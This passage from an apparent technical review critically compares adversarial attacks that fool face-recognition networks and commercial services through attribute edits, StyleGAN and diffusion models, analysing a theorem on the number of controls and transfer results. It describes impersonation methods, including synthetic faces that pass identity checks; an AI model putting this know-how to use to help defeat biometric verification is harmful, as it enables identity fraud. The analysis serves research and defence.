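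With full access, PGD impersonated almost everyone despite its small pixel bound. The success rates are too close to 100% to rank the methods. They also offer little evidence that choosing the attributes carefully helps, since even random attributes succeeded on nearly every face. A stricter threshold might have revealed differences between the attacks, as it did between SemanticAdv's attributes.

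Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019) reached a somewhat lower rate of about 90% in *Adversarial Image Translation*. Their method changes the hair colour, makeup or eyeglasses in a photograph to a chosen style while steering the image towards the target person.

Success rates fall much further when the attacker has to keep the edit small. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked seven face-recognition networks with BoundStyle, which searches StyleGAN3's latent codes and caps how far the code may move. They tested dodging, which is usually easier than impersonation, on 216 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The networks still matched about 93% of the pairs on average with the smallest cap and about 46% with the largest. The false positive rate was one in 100, which is generous and makes dodging harder.

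At the largest cap, people were also much worse at matching the edited faces to the originals. The cap therefore partly serves the same purpose as the pixel bound in PGD, but it has to be fairly tight, and most attacks fail at that level.

A second attack, DiffPrivate, edits faces with a diffusion model and reduced the average to about 36% at its largest setting. But Shapira and colleagues found strong signs that it also adds invisible pixel noise. Its changes contained considerably more fine detail than BoundStyle's, as noise would. An attack can therefore run entirely through a face editor and still succeed partly through the kind of change that a pixel attack makes. The same could be true of SemanticAdv, which has hundreds of thousands of mixing numbers, and this is worth checking because its plain edits failed.

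## Theory and synthetic tests of the number of controls

How much an extra control helps an attacker depends on how far the control may move and how strongly the target network responds to it. Joshi and colleagues try to isolate the effect of the number of controls in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, first with a small synthetic experiment and then with a theorem about a linear classifier.

The paper introduces this work with a sentence that calls single-attribute attacks more powerful than multi-attribute ones. This must be a slip, because the paper goes on to argue that more freedom should make attacks more effective, and in its tables the best multi-attribute attack beat the best single-attribute one.

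### An experiment with 100 pixels

Joshi and colleagues took one image of each digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and shrank the ten images to 10 by 10 pixels. They made each of 500 data points by picking one of the ten images at random and adding Gaussian noise. A two-layer network trained to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 classified 99.6% of its test points correctly.

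The attacker could change a point only along $k$ directions in the 100-dimensional pixel space. The columns of a matrix $U$ hold these directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. There were two kinds of attack:

$$\text{additive: }\tilde x=x+Ua,\qquad\text{multiplicative: }\tilde x=U\,\text{diag}(\delta)\,U^Tx.$$

In the additive attack, the attacker chooses the $k$ numbers in $a$, which set how much of each direction to add to the image. In the multiplicative attack, $U^Tx$ measures how much of each direction the image contains, and the attacker rescales those amounts by the $k$ numbers in $\delta$. If an image contains 3 units of one direction and none of another, adding 1 to each gives 4 and 1, while doubling each gives 6 and 0, so multiplication cannot introduce a direction that the image lacks. The multiplicative attack also discards everything in the image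 outside the $k$ directions.

Joshi and colleagues tested values of $k$ up to 50. The network's accuracy fell as $k$ grew, and the additive attack was stronger than the multiplicative one at every $k$. Passing the attacked image through a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, weakened both attacks. They conclude that transformations that are more nonlinear give weaker attacks, which they find somewhat surprising.

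The first result is what one would expect. The conclusion about nonlinearity is doubtful, because for a given image the multiplicative attack is also linear in the numbers the attacker chooses. Most of an MNIST image is black, and the rectifier erases any change that would push a black pixel below zero. It may therefore weaken the attack simply by removing useful changes, whether or not nonlinearity matters in general. The description of the experiment also gives no limit on the size of $a$ or $\delta$, so the additive attack may have done better partly because it could change the image more.

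### The theorem

The theorem concerns the additive attack on a simpler problem. There are two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points, and the classifier is linear. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used the same model to study how much training data a robust classifier needs. Joshi and colleagues adapt their argument to an attacker with $k$ directions and obtain

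$$P_{err}\le\exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(\langle w,\theta\rangle-k\,N\,\|w^TU\|_\infty\,\epsilon\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $P_{err}$ is the probability that a random point can be pushed to the wrong answer by some permitted attack.
- $\theta$ is the centre of one class and $-\theta$ the centre of the other. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel.
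- $w$ is the classifier's list of weights, scaled to length 1. The sign of the weighted sum of the pixels decides the answer.
- $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ is that sum at the centre of the first class, or the average margin in favour of the right answer.
- $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change.
- $\|w^TU\|_\infty$ is the classifier's largest response to one unit of any of the $k$ directions.
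- $N$, which the paper writes as $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$, converts the limit on pixels into a limit on the attacker's numbers. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the sizes of the $k$ numbers in $a$ add up to at most $N\epsilon$.

The theorem applies only if the subtracted term is no larger than the average margin.

The proof starts from the score in favour of the right answer. Without an attack, this score is a Gaussian variable with mean $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An attack lowers it by some amount, and the classifier errs if the score reaches zero. The proof bounds the largest possible reduction in three steps:

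1. Because the sizes in $a$ add up to at most $N\epsilon$, each of them separately is at most $N\epsilon$. The proof keeps only this second, weaker limit. The imagined attacker then has more freedom than the real one, which is safe when the aim is an upper bound on errors.
2. Under the weaker limit, the best attack sets every number in $a$ to $N\epsilon$ or $-N\epsilon$, whichever lowers the score. The reduction is $N\epsilon$ times the sum of the classifier's responses to the $k$ directions, ignoring their signs.
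3. None of the $k$ responses exceeds $\|w^TU\|_\infty$, so their sum is at most $k\|w^TU\|_\infty$.

The total reduction is therefore at most $kN\|w^TU\|_\infty\epsilon$. A standard bound on the tail of a Gaussian turns this into the exponential above.

### $k$ or its square root

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* states the theorem with $k$ in the main paper but with $\sqrt k$ in the supplement, and a remark after the theorem in the main paper also refers to a "$\sqrt k$ term". The proof in the supplement yields $k$. A square root would be correct if the bound used the $L_2$ norm of the $k$ responses, because their sum is at most $\sqrt k$ times that norm. The supplement uses the $L_2$ norm in the theorem's condition, but its bound combines $\sqrt k$ with the largest single response, which is not valid in general. For example, four responses of 1 sum to 4, but $\sqrt4$ times the largest response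 is only 2.

The proof could also have avoided the factor $k$. Its first step shows that the absolute values of the entries of $a$ add up to at most $N\epsilon$, so the attacker does best by putting the whole amount into the direction with the largest response. That lowers the score by at most $N\|w^TU\|_\infty\epsilon$.

Suppose the average margin is 3, $\sigma$ is 1, and the product $N\|w^TU\|_\infty\epsilon$ stays at 0.1. The three versions give these upper bounds on the error:

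| Directions | Factor $k$ (proved) | Factor $\sqrt k$ (supplement's statement) | No factor (tighter proof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With the factor $k$, the bound rises from 4% at 5 directions to 61% at 20. At 30 directions it is 100% and no longer rules anything out. But most of this growth comes from the loose step in the proof.

The last column holds the product at 0.1 artificially, so it doesn't show that the number of directions is irrelevant. $N$ is always at least $\sqrt k$, and it equals $k$ if each direction is a single pixel. The tighter bound then grows with $k$ through $N$, and the published one grows with $k^2$. For single pixels, the most the attacker can lower the score is exactly $\epsilon$ times the sum of the $k$ weights, again ignoring signs, which grows roughly in proportion to $k$.

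### What an upper bound can support

The theorem gives an upper bound on how often the classifier can be wrong. This is useful to the defender when $k$ is small, but a large bound at high $k$ does not show that an attack succeeds. In the example with 20 directions, the published bound is 61%, but the tighter proof shows that the true error is below 2%. Joshi and colleagues present their bounds as showing that semantic adversarial examples exist, but that would require a lower bound on the error.

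The theorem also covers only a linear model, with two Gaussian classes and changes that add up along straight lines. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not apply directly to deep classifiers, and it proves nothing about generators such as Fader Networks and AttGAN. Schmidt and colleagues found that the right kind of classifier depends on the data, which is a further reason for caution. For Gaussian classes, a linear classifier is as robust as any. For MNIST digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, a network needs far fewer training examples to become robust if it first applies a nonlinear step that pushes each pixel towards black or white. The same step made no significant difference on small colour photographs.

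Another difference is that the theorem's model limits pixel changes to $\epsilon$, while real attribute attacks limit the sliders but not the pixels. Without $\epsilon$, the attacker in the model would need only one direction that affects the classifier's output, because a large enough step along it would change any answer. The number of controls therefore matters only when their use is also limited.

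### Random directions in deep networks

Better evidence on the number of directions comes from Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They ran PGD against image classifiers but restricted its changes to a randomly chosen subspace for each image. Their largest test used a ResNet-50 and 10,000 photographs with 150,528 input values each. The attack's success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

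They also found a simple trade-off. If the attacker controls $k$ of $d$ dimensions, the success rate depends almost entirely on

$$\epsilon\left(\frac kd\right)^{1/q},$$

where $q$ is 1 if $\epsilon$ limits the maximum norm and 2 if it limits the $L_2$ norm. With the maximum norm, an attacker who loses half the pixels can make up for it by doubling the change to each of the others. With the $L_2$ norm, losing three quarters of the dimensions has the same effect as halving the allowed change.

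Godfrey and colleagues derive the formula from a linear classifier, as the theorem does, but they calculate exactly the smallest change that flips the classification and then average it over random subspaces. The results on three deep networks fit the formula closely, which is good evidence that the number of dimensions matters in practice, at least when the directions are random.

Attribute directions can't be random, or the attacks on gender classifiers would have failed. Each of Joshi and colleagues' photographs has 196,608 values, so an attacker with three random directions controls one dimension in 65,536. Under the $L_2$ version of the formula, she would need to change the image 256 times as much as an attacker who controls every pixel. If a pixel attack succeeded by changing each value by one brightness level, the three random directions would need a typical change of 256 levels, more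 than the whole range from black to white. This is a large extrapolation of the formula, but three attribute values fooled the gender classifier on nearly every face. A slider for age or chubbiness changes thousands of pixels together, in a pattern that a gender classifier would plausibly respond to, and may change them by a large amount. Godfrey and colleagues note that well-chosen subspaces can do better than random ones.

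### More controls than pixels

In the attacks of Joshi and colleagues, the search really is small: between one and six attribute values. SemanticAdv, the feature-map attack by Qiu and colleagues, uses a separate mixing number for every entry in a feature map. In the StarGAN design that Choi and colleagues published, the feature maps just before the network enlarges the image have a quarter of the image's height and width, and there are 256 of them. For a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels, this gives

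$$28\times28\times256=200{,}704$$

mixing numbers. The photograph itself has only $112\times112\times3=37{,}632$ pixel values. The retrained StarGAN in the attack is twice as wide, with 512 feature maps, and so has 401,408 mixing numbers, or nearly eleven for every pixel value.

By this count, SemanticAdv has more free variables than a pixel attack, so its search space is not small. But the raw count overstates the attacker's freedom, and when Qiu and colleagues compared layers, success did not rise steadily with the number of variables.

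The decoder removes much of that freedom because it outputs only 37,632 pixel values, however many mixing numbers go in. For small adjustments, at least 363,776 (91%) of the 401,408 independent directions in which the attacker could move the mixing numbers therefore leave the picture unchanged. In the published design, each feature-map entry also affects a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the final picture, so changing one pixel on its own would require adjusting many entries whose effects cancel everywhere else.

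The limits of 0 and 1 on the mixing numbers restrict the attacker further, because each entry can move only towards its edited value. If the direction of the edit has nothing to do with the direction that would help the attack, about half the entries can only make things worse, and the attacker should leave them alone. The other half can still add up to a lot. Suppose the edit changes every entry by 0.1, and a change of 1 in an entry alters the distance to the target person by 0.0001. Then 200,000 helpful entries could together reduce the distance by

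$$200{,}000\times0.1\times0.0001=2,$$

which is the entire distance between two embeddings at right angles. If the edit changed only 5% of the entries, the reduction would be 0.1.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can choose each entry freely, but the smoothness penalty discourages neighbouring entries from having different mixing numbers. Each 28-by-28 grid has 1,512 pairs of neighbours, so 512 grids have 774,144. If the mixing numbers alternated between 0 and 1 like a chessboard, the penalty as Qiu and colleagues print it, with the script's default weight of 0.01, would be about 7,741. The other part of the loss can fall by at most 0.76, when two embeddings move from a distance of 2 to the loosest threshold, 1.24. For the penalty not to exceed that gain, the differences between neighbours would have to average no more than about 0.01.

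On these figures, the mixing numbers are nearly constant within each grid, so the attacker mostly controls one level for each of the 512 grids, far more than six sliders but far fewer than 37,632 pixels. This result depends on the penalty being a sum, as in the printed formula. If the code averaged over the pairs instead, the penalty would be at most 0.02 for the chessboard and would hardly restrict the search. Running the attack with exactly one mixing number per grid would show how much of its success depends on the other 400,000.

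## Transfer to unseen models and commercial services

An attacker usually lacks full access to a company's face-recognition system, so the images she makes using her own network must transfer to the company's. Qiu and colleagues found that SemanticAdv transferred better than the pixel attacks they tested. Two other groups later compared SemanticAdv with their own methods, and in most of their tests a pixel-bounded attack transferred better.

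### Transfer between similar networks

Qiu and colleagues took the pictures that had fooled one of their four ResNets and gave them to the other three. The test threshold was one false match in 1,000. They made some of the pictures with the same threshold and others with a stricter one, one false match in 10,000. Each range below covers the three networks that the attacker had not used:

| Network used to make the picture | SemanticAdv, same threshold | Carlini-Wagner, same threshold | SemanticAdv, stricter threshold | Carlini-Wagner, stricter threshold |
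|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 12.0–16.9% | 2.9–5.4% | 61.7–87.4% | 21.8–42.2% |
| ResNet-101, softmax | 10.8–23.6% | 3.2–8.0% | 83.7–88.8% | 53.0–61.7% |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 2.3–4.0% | 0.7–1.7% | not reported | not reported |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 1.8–4.8% | 0.5–2.0% | not reported | not reported |

SemanticAdv transferred better than Carlini-Wagner for every pair of networks, but the generation threshold mattered more than the choice of attack. For all six pairs that allow the comparison, Carlini-Wagner with the stricter threshold transferred better than SemanticAdv with the looser one.

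A picture made at the stricter setting can be further from the target person on another network and still be accepted. Suppose the softmax ResNet-50 puts pictures 0.4 further from the target person than the softmax ResNet-101 did. A picture made at a distance of 0.60 would then be at about 1.0, so the ResNet-50 would accept it at its looser threshold, 1.18, but reject it at its stricter one, 0.66. A picture made at 1.24 would be at about 1.64 and fail at both thresholds.

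When both thresholds were one in 10,000, SemanticAdv almost never transferred, succeeding on 0.5% of pictures for one pair of networks and on none for the other eleven pairs. An attacker could still aim for a distance well below the test threshold, but Qiu and colleagues tried that only against commercial services.

Pictures made to fool the cosine networks transferred worst. These networks were also the easiest to attack with full access, so the search may have changed the face less before it stopped.

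This experiment's design favours SemanticAdv. The Carlini-Wagner attack penalises pixel changes, so its pictures tend to end up only just past the threshold, which makes it a weak baseline for transfer. Qiu and colleagues did not test transfer between these networks with MI-FGSM, an attack designed for that purpose. They also edited each face in 17 ways and do not say whether the transfer rates count every successful picture or only the best one for each face.

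The four networks also share a basic design, and Qiu and colleagues trained all of them on the same photo dataset, MS-Celeb-1M. A system built by someone else is likely to differ more.

### Adding a pixel attack to an edited face

SemanticAdv might transfer better simply because its pictures contain an attribute edit as well as an attack. To check this, Qiu and colleagues edited faces with StarGAN in the ordinary way and then ran Carlini-Wagner on the edited pictures. They made the pictures against the ResNet-101 with softmax loss and again tested at one false match in 1,000:

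| Tested on | Generation threshold | Carlini-Wagner | StarGAN, then Carlini-Wagner | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 1 in 1,000 | 7.9% | 14.5% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 1 in 1,000 | 8.0% | 8.5% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50, softmax | 1 in 10,000 | 53.0% | 61.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 1 in 10,000 | 57.9% | 57.0% | 83.7% |
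| ResNet-101, cosine | 1 in 10,000 | 61.7% | 69.5% | 88.8% |

The edit helped Carlini-Wagner a little in most cases, but the combined attack never matched SemanticAdv. The combined attack's rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 pictures and a margin of error of about seven points for the higher rates. The gaps of 19 to 27 points at the stricter threshold are much larger than that margin.

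So the search over feature maps contributes something that an edit plus a Carlini-Wagner attack does not, but it is less clear that this contribution comes from the meaning of the edit. Carlini-Wagner penalizes every pixel change, even when it starts from an edited face, while SemanticAdv penalizes only unevenness in the mixing numbers. Running MI-FGSM on the edited faces, with a bound wide enough to match SemanticAdv's total change, would have been a harder test.

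### Three commercial services in 2020

Qiu and colleagues then tested the pictures on three commercial services: Megvii's Face++, Alibaba's AliYun and Microsoft's Azure. They submitted finished pictures and did not use the services' responses to improve them. SemanticAdv's generation threshold was 0.30, the lowest they used.

The strongest pixel-bounded rival was M-DI²-FGSM, a version of MI-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step so that the attack does not depend too closely on one network. It could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. The published percentages imply about 200 pairs of people per service, and the counts below follow from them:

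| Service and test threshold | SemanticAdv | M-DI²-FGSM | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++, 1 in 1,000 | 132 of 195 (67.7%) | 110 of 196 (56.1%) | 11.6 (2 to 21) |
| Face++, 1 in 10,000 | 94 of 195 (48.2%) | 66 of 196 (33.7%) | 14.5 (5 to 24) |
| AliYun, 1 in 1,000 | 73 of 200 (36.5%) | 60 of 200 (30.0%) | 6.5 (−3 to 16) |
| AliYun, 1 in 10,000 | 39 of 200 (19.5%) | 36 of 200 (18.0%) | 1.5 (−6 to 9) |
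| Azure, likelihood of 0.5 | 30 of 192 (15.6%) | 23 of 191 (12.0%) | 3.6 (−3 to 10) |

Azure did not publish thresholds for particular false positive rates, so Qiu and colleagues counted two faces as a match when Azure gave a likelihood of at least 0.5 that they belonged to the same person.

Only the gaps on Face++ are too large to attribute easily to chance. The intervals are calculated as if the two attacks used separate samples of people. They probably used the same pairs, so a pair-by-pair comparison could be more precise, but it would need the individual results. SemanticAdv did better on all three services, but this is weaker evidence than three independent tests would give, because the services were tested on the same pictures.

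The false-match rates stated for the thresholds are also unreliable, at least for these photographs. At its threshold of one false match in 1,000, Face++ accepted 4 of 196 unedited faces as the target person, when about 0.2 would be expected.

A bigger problem is that the two attacks did not have equal room to change the picture. SemanticAdv's success depends heavily on the generation threshold, as the rates at the looser test threshold show:

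| Attack | Face++ | AliYun | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv, generation threshold 1.24 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| SemanticAdv, generation threshold 0.60 | 58.3% | 24.0% | 5.7% |
| SemanticAdv, generation threshold 0.30 | 67.7% | 36.5% | 15.6% |
| M-DI²-FGSM, up to 8 levels per pixel | 56.1% | 30.0% | 12.0% |

At 0.60, which is already strict, SemanticAdv was two points ahead on Face++ and behind on the other two services. It led on all three services only at 0.30, where its edits are most visible. The pixel attacks were tested at a single setting, and a larger bound would almost certainly have raised their success too. The commercial tests therefore show that one strong setting of SemanticAdv beat one moderate setting of the pixel attacks. A fair comparison would use attacks that alter the images to the same visible degree.

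One choice, however, favored MI-FGSM over SemanticAdv. Qiu and colleagues ran the ensemble version of MI-FGSM, which attacks several networks at once and should transfer better, while SemanticAdv used a single ResNet-101. Even so, MI-FGSM did slightly worse than M-DI²-FGSM on every service.

### SemanticAdv in the SAA-StarGAN tests

Khedr and colleagues compared SemanticAdv with MI-FGSM on a wider range of networks in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*. They made pictures against FaceNet or ArcFace, kept the successful ones and tried them on nine other networks at one false match in 1,000. MI-FGSM again had a limit of 8 levels per pixel, and their own attack, SAA-StarGAN, edited only the top-ranked attribute. These are the impersonation rates, in per cent:

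| Tested on | MI-FGSM, from FaceNet | SemanticAdv, from FaceNet | SAA-StarGAN, from FaceNet | MI-FGSM, from ArcFace | SemanticAdv, from ArcFace | SAA-StarGAN, from ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 13.4 | 32.4 | 46.8 | – | – | – |
| FaceNet | – | – | – | 29.3 | 30.4 | 37.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 31.5 | 25.8 | 17.5 | 27.6 |
| CosFace | 29.1 | 22.1 | 40.3 | 48.9 | 32.6 | 54.2 |
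| SphereFace | 31.6 | 29.0 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 45.6 | 62.1 |
| MobileFace | 28.3 | 28.1 | 48.2 | 65.8 | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 47.3 | 65.6 |
| IR50, softmax loss | 21.7 | 16.2 | 37.8 | 51.9 | 37.5 | 65.9 |
| IR50, CosFace loss | 29.9 | 19.5 | 35.5 | 69.7 | 45.0 | 80.5 |
| IR50, SphereFace loss | 21.8 | 14.7 | 36.2 | 52.7 | 30.7 | 58.5 |
| Average | 25.2 | 23.1 | 42.6 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 58.4 |

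MI-FGSM beat SemanticAdv on eight of the nine unseen networks, whichever network the attacker used to make the pictures. With about 5,000 pictures per attack, a two-point gap is hard to explain by chance. The two attacks were level on MobileFace when the pictures were made with FaceNet. In the dodging tests, MI-FGSM did better on all nine networks when the pictures were made with FaceNet, and on seven of the nine when they were made with ArcFace.

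Shapira and colleagues measure transfer by dividing an attack's success on unseen networks by its success with full access, so 1 would be perfect transfer. The same calculation on the ArcFace pictures gives 0.39 for SemanticAdv, 0.51 for MI-FGSM and 0.59 for SAA-StarGAN. SemanticAdv's slightly lower success with full access therefore doesn't account for its lower success on unseen networks.

SAA-StarGAN transferred best to every network, for both impersonation and dodging. The abstract reports an 80.5% success rate and a lead of 35.5 points over existing methods. Both figures come from the single best result in the table, and the lead is over SemanticAdv. The best earlier attack on that network, MI-FGSM, reached 69.7%, 10.8 points behind SAA-StarGAN. Averaged over all nine networks, SAA-StarGAN led MI-FGSM by 17 points when transferring from FaceNet and by 8 when transferring from ArcFace.

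Khedr and colleagues credit the choice of attribute for SAA-StarGAN's transfer results. A baseline that edited two randomly chosen attributes did about as well as SemanticAdv on average, which fits this explanation. But SAA-StarGAN also blends feature maps differently, and no transfer test combines its blending with a random attribute. Attacks that changed the two top-ranked attributes transferred slightly worse on average than attacks that changed one.

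Khedr and colleagues' test of a score-only attacker is better evidence for the ranking. This attacker adds one attribute at a time and stops if the face no longer resembles the original closely enough. Compared with random ordering in the same search, ranking the attributes raised the average success rate by 13 to 30 points for impersonation and by 10 to 55 points for dodging. However, this attacker can rank the attributes on the system it is attacking, whereas in a transfer attack the ranking has to carry over from another network.

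### Adv-Attribute

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, also set out to improve the transfer of attribute edits, using StyleGAN. Adding a fixed vector $z_i$ to a photograph's latent code $m$ changes one attribute, such as the smile, and Jia and colleagues add a second vector $n_i$ that carries the attack:

$$x'=G\Bigl(m+\sum_i(z_i+n_i)\Bigr).$$

The five attributes are smiling, eyeglasses, moustache, blurriness and pale skin. For each one, a small network produces $n_i$ from the difference between the attacker's and the target person's features inside a face-recognition network. Training balances two losses. The first falls as the edited face's embedding approaches the target person's. The second, the stealth loss, keeps the norm of $z_i+n_i$ small and its direction close to that of $z_i$.

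Jia and colleagues refine the attack by training, at each step, only the small network whose attribute would currently help most. They also recalculate the loss weights at each step to make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the two losses have gradients of 3 and −1 for a parameter, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 cancel them exactly. When the gradients cancel, neither loss can fall further without the other rising. A minimum weight for each loss ensures that both continue to affect the training.

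For the tests they paired 100 source faces with 10 target faces from each of two collections, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, a sharper version of part of CelebA. They used three face-recognition networks, attacked two of them together and tested the result on the third. The threshold was lenient, at one false match in 100. Each cell gives the success rate on FFHQ and then on CelebA-HQ:

| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
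|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 19.3%, 26.0% | 21.8%, 29.9% | 2.6%, 3.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 21.0%, 26.8% | 11.9%, 21.7% | 3.4%, 4.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 16.3%, 27.3% | 16.2%, 28.2% | 2.0%, 3.3% |
| SemanticAdv | 8.5%, 10.3% | 13.9%, 19.4% | 5.8%, 9.0% |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3%, 44.3% | 49.9%, 50.2% | 31.9%, 31.8% |

SemanticAdv did worse than PGD on IR152 and MobileFace but better on FaceNet. It also did worse than Carlini-Wagner on IR152 and MobileFace, although Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite.

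Adv-Attribute had by far the highest success rates, but its refinements explain little of the lead. Removing the choice of attribute at each step lowered the rates by 0.6 to 3.8 points, and removing the rebalancing lowered them by at most 1.6. Most of the gain must come from the basic design, in which $n_i$ can move the latent code in any direction, though this raises the stealth loss. The named attribute may contribute little to the attack's success, as with SemanticAdv, whose plain edits almost never succeeded.

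The strength of the pixel attacks in this test is uncertain. Jia and colleagues say they set the limit to 0.3, based on the average pixel change that Adv-Attribute makes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that would be about 76 levels out of 255. Their image-quality scores suggest typical changes of about 8 levels for Adv-Attribute and 9 for PGD, if the errors are in brightness levels. Either 0.3 refers to a different scale or the pixel attacks stayed far below the limit.

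### Why the results disagree

The most likely reason for SemanticAdv's poor results is its generation threshold, which neither Khedr and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues report. If they set it equal to the test threshold, the search would have stopped as soon as it fooled the source network. In Qiu and colleagues' test, lowering the threshold from 1.24 to 0.30 raised success on Face++ from 20% to 68%. In their basic form, PGD and MI-FGSM instead take all their steps and keep moving towards the target person as far as the pixel bound allows.

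The choice of edit may also have hurt SemanticAdv's results. Khedr and colleagues describe the method as changing a random or fixed attribute, and their rules did not allow it to search for the edit that would transfer best.

Papers use different thresholds, photographs and source networks, which complicates comparisons but doesn't fully explain why their results differ. Jia and colleagues used a threshold ten times as lenient as Khedr and colleagues did, and attacked two networks at once. Both choices should make transfer easier, yet MI-FGSM succeeded on 12% to 22% of faces against MobileFace in Jia and colleagues' test, compared with 66% when Khedr and colleagues transferred pictures from ArcFace. SemanticAdv succeeded on 14% to 19%, compared with 52%. Since both attacks were weaker, the cause is probably the set-up, such as a different version of MobileFace or the ten people chosen as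 targets, rather than anything peculiar to attribute edits.

FaceNet is the only network on which SemanticAdv beat the pixel attacks in both re-tests. According to *SIDeR* (2026), attacks generally transfer poorly to FaceNet because its features differ from those of networks trained like ArcFace. Edits may therefore transfer better than pixel attacks between dissimilar networks. But when Khedr and colleagues generated adversarial images against FaceNet, SemanticAdv beat MI-FGSM on ArcFace but not on the other eight networks, so the pattern is weak.

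In all three papers, the proposed method performed best. Researchers know how to tune their own attack and have little reason to tune a rival as carefully. The re-tests compare SemanticAdv and MI-FGSM more neutrally because both were baselines there, though not perfectly, since SemanticAdv has more settings to get wrong: the attribute, the layer, the generation threshold and the quality of the retrained StarGAN. MI-FGSM mainly needs a bound and a number of steps.

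On balance, these tests do not support a general claim that attribute edits transfer better than pixel-bounded changes. SemanticAdv can beat a moderate pixel attack if the attacker aims for a very low distance, but it usually lost with the settings that other researchers chose. SAA-StarGAN and Adv-Attribute did much better, but the only evidence comes from their inventors' own tests.

### Newer editors

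More recent comparisons leave out SemanticAdv. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) cites it but tests other methods. Its own attack adapts Stable Diffusion separately to each pair of faces by training a small set of extra weights, and it uses no list of attributes. A second attack, *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), adds a short text description of the target person and confines the changes mostly to the face.

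Both papers use four face-recognition networks, attack three and test on the fourth, at one false match in 100. They take 1,000 source faces and five target faces from each of FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. Average success over the four networks and two collections was:

| Attack | How it changes the picture | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original photograph | 4.3% |
| TI-DIM | Pixel noise | 41.4% |
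| TIP-IM | Pixel noise | 50.0% |
| Adv-Diffusion | Diffusion model | 57.1% |
| CLIP2Protect | Make-up, through StyleGAN | 61.2% |
| P3-Mask | Pixel noise | 69.6% |
| DiffAM | Make-up, through a diffusion model | 74.5% |
| Adv-CPG | Diffusion model | 79.7% |
| DiffAIM | Diffusion model | 82.9% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 84.9% |
| Adv-TGD | Diffusion model | 85.9% |

The best attacks now use a diffusion model, but using a generator does not guarantee better transfer. P3-Mask, the strongest noise attack, beat both CLIP2Protect and the latent-space attack that *Adv-Diffusion* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced. P3-Mask also trails the two newest attacks by much less on FaceNet, where it reached 56% to 58% and they reached about 63%.

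The two papers report the same figures for every rival method, so they amount to one comparison with two new entries. The results also depend on a lenient threshold and a small number of targets. MobileFace accepted 13.6% of the unedited CelebA-HQ faces as the target person, although its threshold should have let through about 1%. Both new attacks deliberately move the facial features towards the target's, so a person might also mistake some of the successful faces for the target.

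Researchers still test such attacks on Face++ and AliYun, but now usually report the average confidence score that each service returns. *Adv-CPG* (2025) reports averages of about 77.5 out of 100 on Face++ and 63.0 on AliYun. DiffAIM, the attack in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025), averaged about 72 on Face++ and 55 on AliYun. *Flux-Guard* (2026) also reports averages.

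These figures are average scores, so they can't be used to update the 67.7% success rate that SemanticAdv reached on Face++ in 2020. Suppose a service accepts pairs that score 75 or more. Ten pictures with an average score of 72 would all fail if each scored 72, but half would succeed if five scored 90 and five scored 54.

### Synthetic faces against Amazon's service

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates on a current commercial service, Amazon's CompareFaces. SemanticAdv edits the attacker's own photograph, whereas Kim and colleagues generate a new face that looks unlike a given person, for instance of another gender, but that the system accepts as that person. Someone could use such a face as a false profile picture and still pass a check with their own face.

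The method also does not improve a picture step by step. It relies on the geometry of the embeddings, which lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Kim and colleagues conjecture that faces sharing an attribute, such as being male, largely fill a smaller sphere of $k$ dimensions inside it. For a randomly chosen embedding, the squared cosine of the angle to the nearest point on the smaller sphere averages

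$$\frac kd.$$

With $k=100$ and $d=512$, the cosine is typically about 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees. Many face-recognition networks accept two faces as the same person at angles up to about 70 degrees. So for most people there should be a face with the chosen attribute that the network matches to theirs, and the attacker can estimate it from a fixed set of similarity scores that the service returns.

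Kim and colleagues compared the method with an earlier diffusion-based attack on faces from CelebA-HQ. They counted a success only if an automatic classifier also found the chosen attribute in the generated face. The ranges cover five attributes:

| Attack | Default threshold (0.8) | Strict threshold (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier diffusion attack, transfer only | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, transfer only | 22.2–62.8% | 1.2–6.6% |
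| Kim and colleagues, with the service's scores | 92.0–99.2% | 8.6–41.0% |

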